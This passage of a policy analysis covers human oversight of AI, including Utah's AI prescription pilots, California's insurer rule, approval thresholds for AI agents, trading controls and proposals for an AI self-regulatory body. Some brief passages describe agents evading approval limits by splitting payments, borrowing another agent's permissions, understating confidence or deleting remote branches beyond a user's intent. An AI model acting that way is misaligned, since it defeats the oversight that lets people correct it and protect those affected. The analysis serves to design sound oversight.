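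Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion, whose system also renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests before the next phase can begin, and with more than 99% of the following 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fail both tests, as would the more generous 97%, although the two trials may not define agreement in the same way. A pass mark has a drawback if the company employs the reviewers, because each objection they raise delays when their employer can stop paying for full review. Independent reviewers would reduce this problem.

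Sampling in phase three can show whether routine performance is getting worse, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the company handles 1,000 a month, a sample of 5–10% will include a serious error only about once every 10 to 20 months, and the reviewer must still recognise it. Reports from pharmacists and patients, or a check of hospital records, could pick up harm that a small sample misses. Under Doctronic's agreement, AI renewals are labelled for pharmacists, who can send any of them to a doctor.

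The system may also change after it passes. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many of its escalations too cautious. But in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomed excess caution in a new system. A version that escalates less often will approve cases that the tested version would have sent to a doctor, and the earlier results provide little evidence of how well it handles them. Clinicians should therefore resume full review after such a change, at least for those cases.

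Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the January launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. On its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, Doctronic told patients that a doctor didn't need to approve each renewal. That describes the later phases and was wrong for phase one. The original agreement ran for 12 months from its signing, so it could continue past October 2026 only with an extension, which it allows for up to a year.

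### First prescriptions and a proposed law

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals and approved three more trials, for first acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health runs the acne trial. A first prescription is harder for the software than a renewal, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. Doctors must still review every acne case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). But Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the new trials could eventually provide care without human review.

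In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello of Stanford had warned about "scope creep", in which a company could substantially change an AI tool after a health system had accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's move to first prescriptions was more open because it required a new agreement with a new company and began again with full review. Even so, the ban on new prescriptions, which officials had cited in April as a safeguard of the Doctronic trial, limited the state's testing for less than six months.

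The state did tighten its terms on liability. In its May memorandum, the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed to remove the denial and to stop the cap from applying to renewals. The acne agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla from limiting its liability in this way at all. As doctors check fewer cases, the company's liability becomes a more important reason for it to be careful.

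On 24 November the office published a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session that would put some of these lessons into general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the bill's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system follows an approved protocol and can act before the provider reviews the action. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review".

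Utah's draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before the output reaches the patient, and it lists five practices that don't count. This test is stricter than the FDA's fourth criterion, which requires only that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A company whose doctors approve prescriptions in batches without reading them might satisfy the FDA's criterion, but under Utah's draft it would probably count as running an autonomous system and have to meet the rules for one. The office has invited comments and describes the text as "not set in stone".

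### California's rule for insurers

Health insurers save money by refusing to pay for care, unlike a prescribing company, which earns money by approving renewals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

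The prohibition doesn't mention approvals, so an insurer can probably still let software approve routine requests. The law thus requires human judgment where a mistake would deprive a patient of care. It also requires insurers to base an AI tool's assessments on the individual patient, not only on group data, and to let the state inspect the tool.

Because SB 1120 binds all the insurers that California regulates, none of them can gain an advantage over the others by automating refusals, as long as the state enforces the law. It doesn't cover health plans in which employers pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely shields those plans from state insurance rules. Most Americans insured through a large employer are in such plans.

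There is little public evidence on whether insurers follow the rule, and an older case shows why a doctor's signature isn't enough to prove that they do. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. Cigna replied that the process covered simple claims for care that patients had already received, and that it sped up payment to doctors.

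California law already reserved medical-necessity denials for licensed professionals, so SB 1120 mainly extended an existing principle to AI. Its clearest addition is the list of what the professional must consider, and reading that material would take more than 1.2 seconds. California's inspectors could test compliance by asking insurers how long reviewers spent on each denial and checking how often the state's independent medical reviewers overturn the fastest denials.

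## Human approval scaled to stakes and reversibility

Doctors in Utah's first trial will check fewer renewals as evidence of safety builds up. A rule can also save reviewers' time by requiring human approval only for actions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Several governments now recommend this for AI agents. It is harder to turn the advice into a minimum that binds competitors, because someone has to decide which actions need approval and check that firms classify theirs honestly.

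### When a review is worth its cost

As a rule of thumb, an action should need approval when

p × L × (1 − r) × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, r is the share of the loss that someone can recover afterwards, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. The left-hand side is the average loss that one review prevents.

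Suppose an AI customer-service agent is about to refund $40. There is a 2% chance that the refund is a mistake, the firm could recover 90% of the money, and a human reviewer would catch 60% of mistakes. A review costs $3 and prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $40 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 5 cents, so the firm should let the agent issue the refund without one.

Now suppose an agent wants to transfer $200,000 to a supplier. The chance of a mistake is 0.5%, but the firm could recover only 10% of the money. With the same 60% chance of catching a mistake, a review prevents an average loss of 0.005 × $200,000 × 0.9 × 0.6, or $540, so a more careful review that costs $15 is worthwhile. If the other numbers stay the same, the $15 review pays for itself on transfers above about $5,600, so a firm could set its approval threshold there.

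The firm could delay transfers instead of reviewing them. If it held each transfer for two days and could cancel it in that time, r might rise to 98%. The review would then prevent only $12 in losses, less than it costs. But a hold helps only if someone notices the mistake before the money leaves.

Automatic checks lower p. If software stops nine in ten mistaken transfers before they reach the reviewer, and the reviewer catches 60% of the rest, the review is still worth $54. The 60% may be optimistic, because a mistake that gets past the software may also be harder for a person to spot.

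### How volume reduces the value of each review

The chance of catching an error, d, depends on how many requests the reviewer handles. If too many requests cut d from 0.6 to 0.01, reviewing the $200,000 transfer prevents only $9 in expected losses, less than the $15 the review costs.

Testers of Anthropic's coding agent became less likely to refuse its actions during a session, with their refusal rate falling from about 17% to about 5%. If the performance of people reviewing transfers fell as much, the transfer size at which review is worth its cost would rise from about $20,000 to about $67,000. Reviewing payments differs from reviewing code, so these amounts only illustrate how much attention matters.

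Requests that are hardly worth reviewing can therefore weaken the review of important ones. Suppose a reviewer handles ten $200,000 transfers a day and prevents an average of $5,400 in losses. A new rule requiring approval for everything adds 490 refunds of $40 each. Even with full attention, reviewing all the refunds would prevent only about $24 in losses. If the extra work cuts d to 0.01 for every request, the whole day's reviews prevent only about $90 in losses, down from $5,400.

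Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this problem "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for Australia's industry department. They warn that it can continue for a long time before any serious mistake reveals it.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum number of reviews per person for each level of risk. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The EU AI Act has no such limit.

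The organisation would first have to find the right maximum. Reid and colleagues suggest giving reviewers plenty of time to check past cases, then comparing the errors they find with those they catch at their normal workload. Planted errors can serve the same purpose. Either test gives the organisation an estimate of d.

### Official frameworks for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched one of the first government frameworks for AI agents, which now includes feedback from more than 60 companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval checkpoints for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. It also recommends them for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.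 Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount.

Read literally, the list would require approval for the $40 refund, because it counts payments as irreversible with no minimum amount. Elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above an amount the organisation chooses. This flexibility is useful in advice, but one company could require approval above $100 and its competitor only above $100,000, and both would be following the framework.

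To enforce a checkpoint, IMDA prefers controls in the surrounding software to instructions in the agent's prompt, which the agent may forget or bypass. For example, a payment system that blocks payments without an approval code is more reliable than an agent told to ask first. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposed action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and very short response times can be signs of rubber-stamping.

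One of the framework's case studies shows what sorting by risk looks like in a company. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
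| 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | People do the work without the agent |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates. The case is evidence that a company can run such a system, but it offers little evidence of whether the system catches serious mistakes.

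By default, the coding agent from Tencent, the Chinese technology company, can read files without asking for approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can last for the whole project. This reduces the number of approval requests, but an old permission may later cover a more dangerous use of the same command. The agent therefore asks again if a command looks suspicious, so the safeguard depends on software recognising the danger.

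On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with another US agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions and want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Leaving that decision to the designers makes sense because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge its risk.

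*AI Standards for Global Impact*, a 2025 report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes a proposal for review thresholds that change with the risk, the context and the level of confidence. Confidence is the weakest basis for a rule because language models frequently misstate it, as Reid and colleagues note. An overconfident agent could therefore avoid review when it most needs it.

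China issued a policy on AI agents on 8 May 2026. According to Forkast, developers must sort an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that requirements will also vary by sector, with mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls for healthcare and public safety, and self-regulation for low-risk sectors.

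Both outlets present the policy as regulation, but Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), posted on the Chinese government's website, calls it implementation guidelines. How tightly it binds companies will probably depend on the standards that follow.

The joint cybersecurity document is also guidance. So is Singapore's framework, according to MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Firms are not fined for ignoring guidance, so it does not change the profits in the earlier two-firm game unless customers, insurers or courts start to expect compliance. The EU AI Act will be binding, but it requires only that oversight be proportionate to risk and sets no thresholds for individual actions.

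### Preset limits in automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote a binding rule for a similar problem in 2010. Trading algorithms could already place more than 1,000 orders a second, far too many for a person to approve. The SEC calculated that a malfunctioning algorithm that kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each could place $720 million of orders in two minutes.

Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no prior check, a practice the industry called "naked" access. Bypassing the broker's systems could make trading faster and cheaper, so a broker that insisted on checks risked losing customers to one that didn't.

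The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended unfiltered, or "naked," access to exchanges. Since July 2011, brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to use automatic controls that reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to be a duplicate. People choose the limits, and staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, but nobody has to approve each order.

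The SEC also made sure traders couldn't get around a limit by splitting up their orders. The limit applies to each customer's total, and brokers must count each order when it enters the market, without waiting for the trade to go through. If a customer has a $1 million limit and trades on five exchanges, the broker may allow $200,000 on each. It can't raise the limit on one exchange just because the customer hasn't used the others. An equivalent rule for an invoice agent would count each payment when the agent instructs the bank and divide one limit among all the accounts the agent can use.

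A broker must control these checks directly rather than rely on a customer's promise to be careful, with a narrow exception for customers that are brokers themselves. Each year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC wanted one standard for all markets partly to reduce regulatory arbitrage. It expected little extra cost for brokers that already managed their risks well, just as the train rule costs least where trains already have two crew members.

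The rule has two weaknesses that would matter for agents. First, each broker sets its own limits. The SEC expects the broker to research the customer, document its reasons and adjust the limit when necessary, but brokers can still compete by offering higher limits.

Requiring companies to have controls also doesn't ensure that the controls work. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had not connected its capital limits to the account where the unwanted shares were building up. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

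Preset limits also suit trading better than many other agent tasks, because every order has a price and a quantity. A limit on an agent that sends emails or deletes files would have to count something else, such as recipients outside the company or files deleted.

### What an approval rule has to specify

A law that merely required approval for "high-stakes actions" would leave each firm to decide how much oversight to pay for. To create a common minimum, the law would have to settle at least six points. The terms below are invented, for an agent that pays invoices:

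| Point to settle | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Classes of action | Payments to known accounts, payments to new accounts, changes to a supplier's details |
| Thresholds | Approval above $5,000 for known accounts, and always for the other two classes |
| Accumulated small actions | Approval once unreviewed payments reach $20,000 in a day, or $5,000 to one supplier in a week |
| Who may approve | A trained employee who did not request the payment and has no more than 60 cases a day |
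| How long the agent waits | Up to two working days, with an alert to a second reviewer after four hours |
| If nobody answers | The agent does not pay |

Without the third line, an agent could split a $200,000 payment into 41 payments of less than $5,000 and never need approval. This could happen without a dishonest employee, because an agent that has learned to finish its tasks quickly might discover that small payments go through faster.

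The limit should cover the whole firm or account, because a limit on each agent would be easy to avoid. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent without permission for an action can ask another agent that has it, and how agents can start other agents to do parts of their work. They recommend checking authority at the moment of each sensitive action. For instance, a supplier's bank details might change after a clerk approves a payment on Monday and before the agent pays on Thursday.

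A total limit also covers a risk that a firm misses if it applies the formula to one action at a time. An agent that misreads the refund policy may repeat the mistake all day. If it wrongly pays 10,000 refunds of $40 and the firm recovers 90%, the loss is still $40,000. Reviewing every refund would be wasteful, but it would be worthwhile to stop the agent after an unusual number of them.

IMDA recommends that an agent not act if its supervisors are unreachable or if the organisation has no approval policy for the action. This is a sensible default for payments, where the usual cost of waiting is a late fee, but it would be dangerous for an agent that needs permission to shut down an overheating machine. The rule should name a safe fallback for such cases, which here would be shutting the machine down. It should also forbid agents from treating silence as consent for ordinary actions. Otherwise,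 a firm could avoid oversight by employing too few reviewers and letting requests expire.

### How often users approve, and how often they need to

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on how people supervise agents. Experienced users of Claude Code moved from approval to live monitoring. New users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

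Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that they may also reflect harder tasks. The study doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The figures predate the change that made automatic approval the default, so these users had to opt in to it.

Anthropic also had its model Claude classify almost a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that average applied to an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would stop it eight times a day, few enough for one person to review each action carefully.

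The average is a poor guide to any particular agent, though. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where agents take many small steps that users can test and reverse. An invoice agent that reads ten documents before each payment would take an irreversible step about once every eleven actions. If it paid 10,000 invoices a month, it would need 10,000 approvals unless the rule exempted small payments.

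A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. That is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. If complex tasks tend to have higher stakes, the tasks that most need supervision are getting less of it. Anthropic suggests the share falls because approving every step becomes unworkable when a task has many steps.

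Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the refund example supports it. The argument is weaker for irreversible actions. Anthropic would rather ensure that people can intervene when it matters, but once an agent has sent $200,000 to a fraudster, it may be too late to intervene. Requiring approval for that small group of actions would still let agents act freely elsewhere.

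Cursor reports that its coding tool interrupts users for approval in only about 7% of conversations. Many commands run without further review because they are on an approved list or stay inside a sealed-off workspace. An automatic classifier checks commands whose safety depends on context and blocks about 4% of them. It gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. With fewer interruptions, users can give each request more attention, but Cursor's figures don't show how many harmful actions the classifier lets through.

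### Deciding what is reversible, and for whom

Whether someone can undo an action often depends on the circumstances. IMDA gives the example of a database change that triggers a contract or sale, which is hard to reverse even if the database entry is easy to correct. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible because it can withdraw access in seconds, but if the agent gave access to the wrong person, Dayos can't take back any files that person has already copied.

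The wording of an instruction can matter too. In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Deleting a local branch may do no harm if the server has a copy, so a list that treats all deletions alike would require too many approvals or too few.

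Asking people to approve only the overall plan would not have solved this, since the user had requested the clean-up. According to Anthropic, people using Claude Code make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Some irreversible mistakes will come from decisions about how to do a task, so a rule needs checkpoints for those too.

A firm that applies the formula to its own accounts will also leave out harm to other people. Suppose an agent wants to email a file with the records of 5,000 customers, and the address has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost the firm $2,000 and each customer $50, and nobody could undo it. With d at 0.6, a $3 review prevents an average loss of only $1.20 to the firm, so the firm will skip it. If the customers' losses are counted too, the review prevents an average loss of about $151.

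The firm would review the email if it expected to compensate customers for as little as 2% of their losses, but liability may not make it pay even that much. A binding rule should therefore count the losses of everyone affected. Where the harm is to someone's health or privacy, always requiring approval may be easier than estimating the harm in dollars.

Firms also have a reason to classify their actions as safer than they are. A firm that puts the chance of a mistaken $200,000 transfer at 0.01%, instead of 0.5%, can value the review at $10.80 and drop it. The firm would need a record of about 30,000 such transfers without a mistake to support that estimate with reasonable confidence, and few firms have one. Risk scores can be debatable even when no one is trying to understate them. In Anthropic's study, Claude rated autonomous cryptocurrency trading at 2.2 out of 10 for risk, about half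 the score for showing patients' medical records to users who asked for them.

Regulators could reduce this problem by writing the first list themselves. Payments to new accounts, permanent deletions and transfers of personal data to outsiders would need approval unless a firm produced evidence that its own safeguards made review unnecessary. This would place the burden of proof on the firm, as the train rule does with railroads. Regulators could also require firms to document their thresholds and have a senior executive certify them each year, as brokers must. Inspectors could then sample the actions taken without approval to find out how many were wrong, what the mistakes cost, and who paid for them.

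## Self-regulatory organisations as setters of supervision minimums

An agency that lists which agent actions need approval must revise the list whenever agents gain new abilities, and its inspectors must know the industry well enough to tell when a review is only a formality. In some industries, firms do much of this work themselves through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor. One of the largest is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. During 2026, AI companies and US officials proposed a similar body for AI.

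### How FINRA makes and enforces rules

A firm that trades securities for customers in the United States has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, contrasts this with stock exchanges. A company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list its shares on another, but a brokerage has no alternative to FINRA and can leave only by giving up the business.

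FINRA drafts its rules and the SEC approves them. A major change goes through public comment and often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

FINRA examines firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it from the industry. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, or roughly $400,000 per member, though large firms pay much more than small ones.

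### A named supervisor for every broker

FINRA's rule *3110. Supervision* comes closest to a minimum of human oversight. It requires a firm to assign each registered employee to a particular supervisor, who is responsible for the employee's work. A principal, a manager licensed to supervise, must also review the firm's transactions and record the review in writing. FINRA lets firms concentrate on the riskier transactions, so a principal doesn't have to study every trade.

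Supervisors may not supervise their own work, report to the people they supervise, or depend on them for their pay. A firm too small to manage this must document why and explain how it supervises those people instead. Each firm must keep a record of its supervisors' names for at least three years, so an examiner who discovers a fraud can find out who should have noticed it.

Some of the checks in Rule 3110 leave evidence, as a clerk's phone call to a supplier would. For example, when a firm changes a customer's address, it must confirm the change with the customer, notify them or follow up in some other way that it can document. But the rule doesn't limit how many brokers or trades one supervisor may handle, and the EU AI Act has the same gap.

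An AI agent is not a registered employee, so the duty to assign a supervisor doesn't cover it directly. The firm must still supervise its business as a whole, including any trades an agent places. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them.

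In FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes six types of agent that member firms are starting to explore, including agents that execute trades, and says that the article creates no new requirements. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* goes further, arguing that a firm's obligations change materially once its AI can act. The law firm is probably right that an examiner would ask how a brokerage supervises a trading agent. But FINRA hasn't required human approval of the agent's trades, so a brokerage that pays for it can't count on its competitors doing the same.

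### Why members might police one another

Suppose twelve firms run payment agents, and a firm that drops its reviewers gains 4 a year, as in the earlier two-firm game. Dropping them also adds a 2% yearly chance of a scandal that scares customers away from all payment agents and costs each of the twelve firms 20. The careless firm's own expected loss is 0.4, so it still profits. The other eleven expect to lose 4.4 between them, more than the careless firm gains, so they have good reason to pay for inspectors.

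Inspectors from the trade may also catch more hollow reviews. If they catch one in five, where outsiders would catch one in fifty, the fine needed to deter hollow reviews falls from 200 to 20. Expulsion is an even stronger threat. A firm that earns 10 a year and discounts future profits at 10% would lose about 100 if expelled, so even a 4% yearly chance of expulsion would offset a gain of 4.

An SRO can also adjust its rules quickly. If a new model let agents work twice as fast, the SRO could revise its caseload limits through the process for minor rule changes. Competitors who privately agreed on how many reviewers to employ might face an antitrust lawsuit, because the agreement would raise their costs and perhaps their prices. Thomas points out, however, that Congress has given FINRA a legal basis for rival firms to coordinate their standards.

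All of this assumes that members suffer when oversight fails. Suppose instead that the harm falls mainly on outsiders, and each firm earns 12 if all of them drop review but 10 if all of them keep it. The members would then vote for the weakest rule their supervisor would accept.

### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators feared that another accident at any plant could threaten all of them. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

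Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people at work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums, so a poor grade can raise an operator's premiums even if nothing has gone wrong.

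Peer pressure can be slow. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The plant stopped only in March 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator with the legal power to close it, ordered a shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in 1988. Counting the people in the control room would not have revealed the problem, because it was staffed throughout.

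INPO is weak evidence that peer inspection can stop a race between competitors. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, and state regulators set their prices, so a careful operator didn't lose customers to a careless one. FINRA's members do compete, which makes FINRA the better comparison for firms that use agents. The insurance link may also be hard to copy. Thomas notes that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government covers a further layer above that.

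### The 2026 proposals for an AI body

Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Thomas starts from the race between developers. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that promises by one company made little sense while its competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its safety testing. Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice, but this relies on Anthropic's own account, and a company that breaks a promise has a reason to blame its rivals.

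Thomas's proposed body would cover catastrophic risks from the most capable models. For example, a model that scored above a threshold in a test of biological risk would need more tests before release. If its developer released it anyway, the body could fine the developer and suspend the model. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association of leading developers, would become the SRO, and a new federal agency would supervise it.

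According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June. Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". Anthropic proposed financial criteria for deciding which developers to cover. OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The companies had reason to want clearer rules, since the government had just used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model and had put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government has since lifted both restrictions.

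Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay on 14 July calling for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the US. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). One would expect rivals to support the plan if a common rule spared them all a race, but it was also easier to agree before anyone had settled who would pay and who would sit on the board.

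Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a rival plan, *Frontier AI Framework* (2026). Under that plan, the government would examine developers itself, and only the government could impose binding consequences.

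President Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that by then the Treasury's proposed body would have answered to a Treasury official. Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new government department was in place.

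No compulsory SRO for AI developers exists yet. In October 2026, the Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* complained that no public authority had the power to evaluate catastrophic risks from AI or stop a model's deployment. The export controls in June show that the government can sometimes stop a deployment, but only by improvising with a law meant for trade.

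### What a rule on supervising agents would add

These proposals mainly concern tests of frontier models, the most capable available, and don't set a minimum level of human supervision for the firms that use agents. Thomas would initially limit membership to organisations with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a handful of models reach. A company that rents such a model to pay invoices would not be a member.

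Thomas does propose that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on a model's tests. They resemble the supervisors in Rule 3110, but they would answer for the tests, not for what an agent later does in a customer's accounts department. An SRO could adapt more of Rule 3110 to agents that make payments:

| Rule 3110 for brokerages | A possible rule for payment agents |
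|---|---|
| Each broker has a named supervisor | Each agent has a named supervisor, with a daily limit on cases |
| Supervisors don't depend on the people they supervise for their pay | The supervisor's bonus doesn't rise with the number of payments |
| A principal records reviews in writing | The log shows what the reviewer opened, changed and rejected |
| The firm confirms or follows up changes to a customer's address | A person confirms a supplier's new bank details by phone |
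| The firm reviews its business at least once a year | Inspectors plant fake invoices, and repeat the test when the model changes |

Membership would have to depend on what a firm's agents do, such as moving other people's money, rather than on who trained the model. That could mean thousands of members. FINRA, an existing SRO, supervises that many firms, but its average cost per member is more than twice the $180,000 a year that the invoice firm in the earlier example would pay clerks to approve every payment. A body for small firms would need cheaper inspections, perhaps by testing a random sample of members each year.

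FINRA could go first, because it already has compulsory membership, trained examiners and a rule on supervision. It could ask the SEC to approve a requirement that brokerages name a supervisor for each AI agent. The requirement would bind only brokerages, but it would show what such a rule costs and whether examiners can enforce it.

### A stock exchange's safety standards

US stock exchanges are also SROs, and by 1 December 2026 one of them, the Long-Term Stock Exchange (LTSE), had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that the standards would require annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards.

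LTSE can remove a company that breaks its listing standards, as Fortune's *Silicon Valley's Long-Term Stock Exchange finally lists its first companies* (2021) explains. But few companies have listed there. The first two were Twilio and Asana in 2021, and Contrary Research's *Long-Term Stock Exchange* counts only three in all. A company that dislikes the examination can list on a larger exchange instead. In the two-firm game, this means a firm loses almost nothing by moving out of the rule's reach, so the rule can't stop a race.

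The standards could still help a careful company prove to investors that it is careful. They would matter more if a leading developer listed on LTSE, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering stock-market listings in July. But according to LTSE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, listed companies currently write their own long-term policies within five broad principles. If the AI standards work the same way, an examiner could confirm that a company follows its policy on agents even if that policy requires no human review.

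### Capture by members

The most familiar objection to an SRO is that the industry will capture it and use it to serve itself. In the early 1990s, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Two economists found in 1994 that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Buying and then selling 1,000 shares at such quotes cost at least $250, compared with $125 at a one-eighth gap.

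The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police these dealers. In August 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to follow up signs that they were coordinating their prices. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Its members gained from this coordination at their customers' expense, so their shared interest worked against enforcement. The same could happen among firms that all save money on hollow reviews.

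FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. If two public governors side with the industry governors, the industry wins 12 to 10. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the interests of the public governors gradually shift away from the public's. In 2026 FINRA asked for a board with an industry majority, which would undo a central reform of 1996. The SEC requires a majority from outside the industry, so FINRA can't make that change alone.

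Thomas proposes making the board harder to capture. A new public member would need the support of a majority of both the industry members and the existing independent members, and the government supervisor could veto the choice. Thomas also replaced an April idea of giving every company a permanent seat with elected industry seats, so that no single developer could easily push through rules that suit it.

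A captured SRO might also write one weak set of rules and stop. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule if the SRO's response is inadequate. For agents, the supervisor might demand a caseload limit within six months. The threat works only if the government is willing to act. A president who thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a smart president may not be willing.

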